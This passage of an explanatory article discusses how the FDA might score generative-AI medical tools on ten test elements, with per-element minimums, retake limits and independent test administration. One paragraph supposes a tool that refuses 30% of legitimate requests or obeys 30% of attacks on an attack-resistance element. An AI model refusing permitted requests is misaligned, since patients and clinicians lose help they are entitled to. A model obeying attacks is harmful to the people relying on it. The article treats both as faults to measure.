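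Doctors and manufacturers had already disagreed about whether the FDA needs a new approach. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that the device lobby AdvaMed considered the agency's powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market. Manufacturers could win lighter evidence requirements before sale and still defeat the new monitoring duties the FDA wants in exchange.

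A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the discussion paper will inform future guidance. ExecutiveGov reports that a draft bill from Senator Cassidy would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis. This could speed up reviews when a supplier updates its model.

### Ten scores and one pass mark

Someone could still average the scores for the ten elements into one. Innolitics welcomes the prospect of a common exam that would let reviewers compare scores across products, and likens it to public leaderboards for language models. Those leaderboards usually rank models by one combined number, and companies would have an obvious reason to advertise their combined score.

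Suppose tool A scores 97% on nine elements but 60% on recognizing emergencies, while tool B scores 90% on all ten. A would rank higher on average, 93.3% to 90%, even though it misjudges two in five emergencies. A third tool that failed every test under S.2 but was perfect on the rest would tie with B at 90%. Requiring at least 85% on each element would reject A and the third tool and accept B.

A minimum score for each element still hides differences within that element. If attacks and legitimate requests each make up half of S.2, a tool scores 85% whether it resists every attack but refuses 30% of legitimate requests, or accepts every legitimate request but obeys 30% of attacks. The minimum therefore has to apply to each half. Severe errors also need their own limit, because a tool could score 98% on S.1 while missing every heart attack in the test.

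Requiring ten passes also makes a good tool more likely to fail by chance. If it has a 95% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all ten is only 60%. Larger tests would reduce this problem, but companies would probably also want retakes, which help bad tools too. A tool with a 20% chance of passing a test has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, so the FDA would need to see every attempt. The agency is considering having an independent organization run the tests and keep the questions secret, and that organization could also record every attempt.

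The minimums would also have to be binding. The FDA cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis flag even though its sensitivity fell below the minimum the company itself had set.
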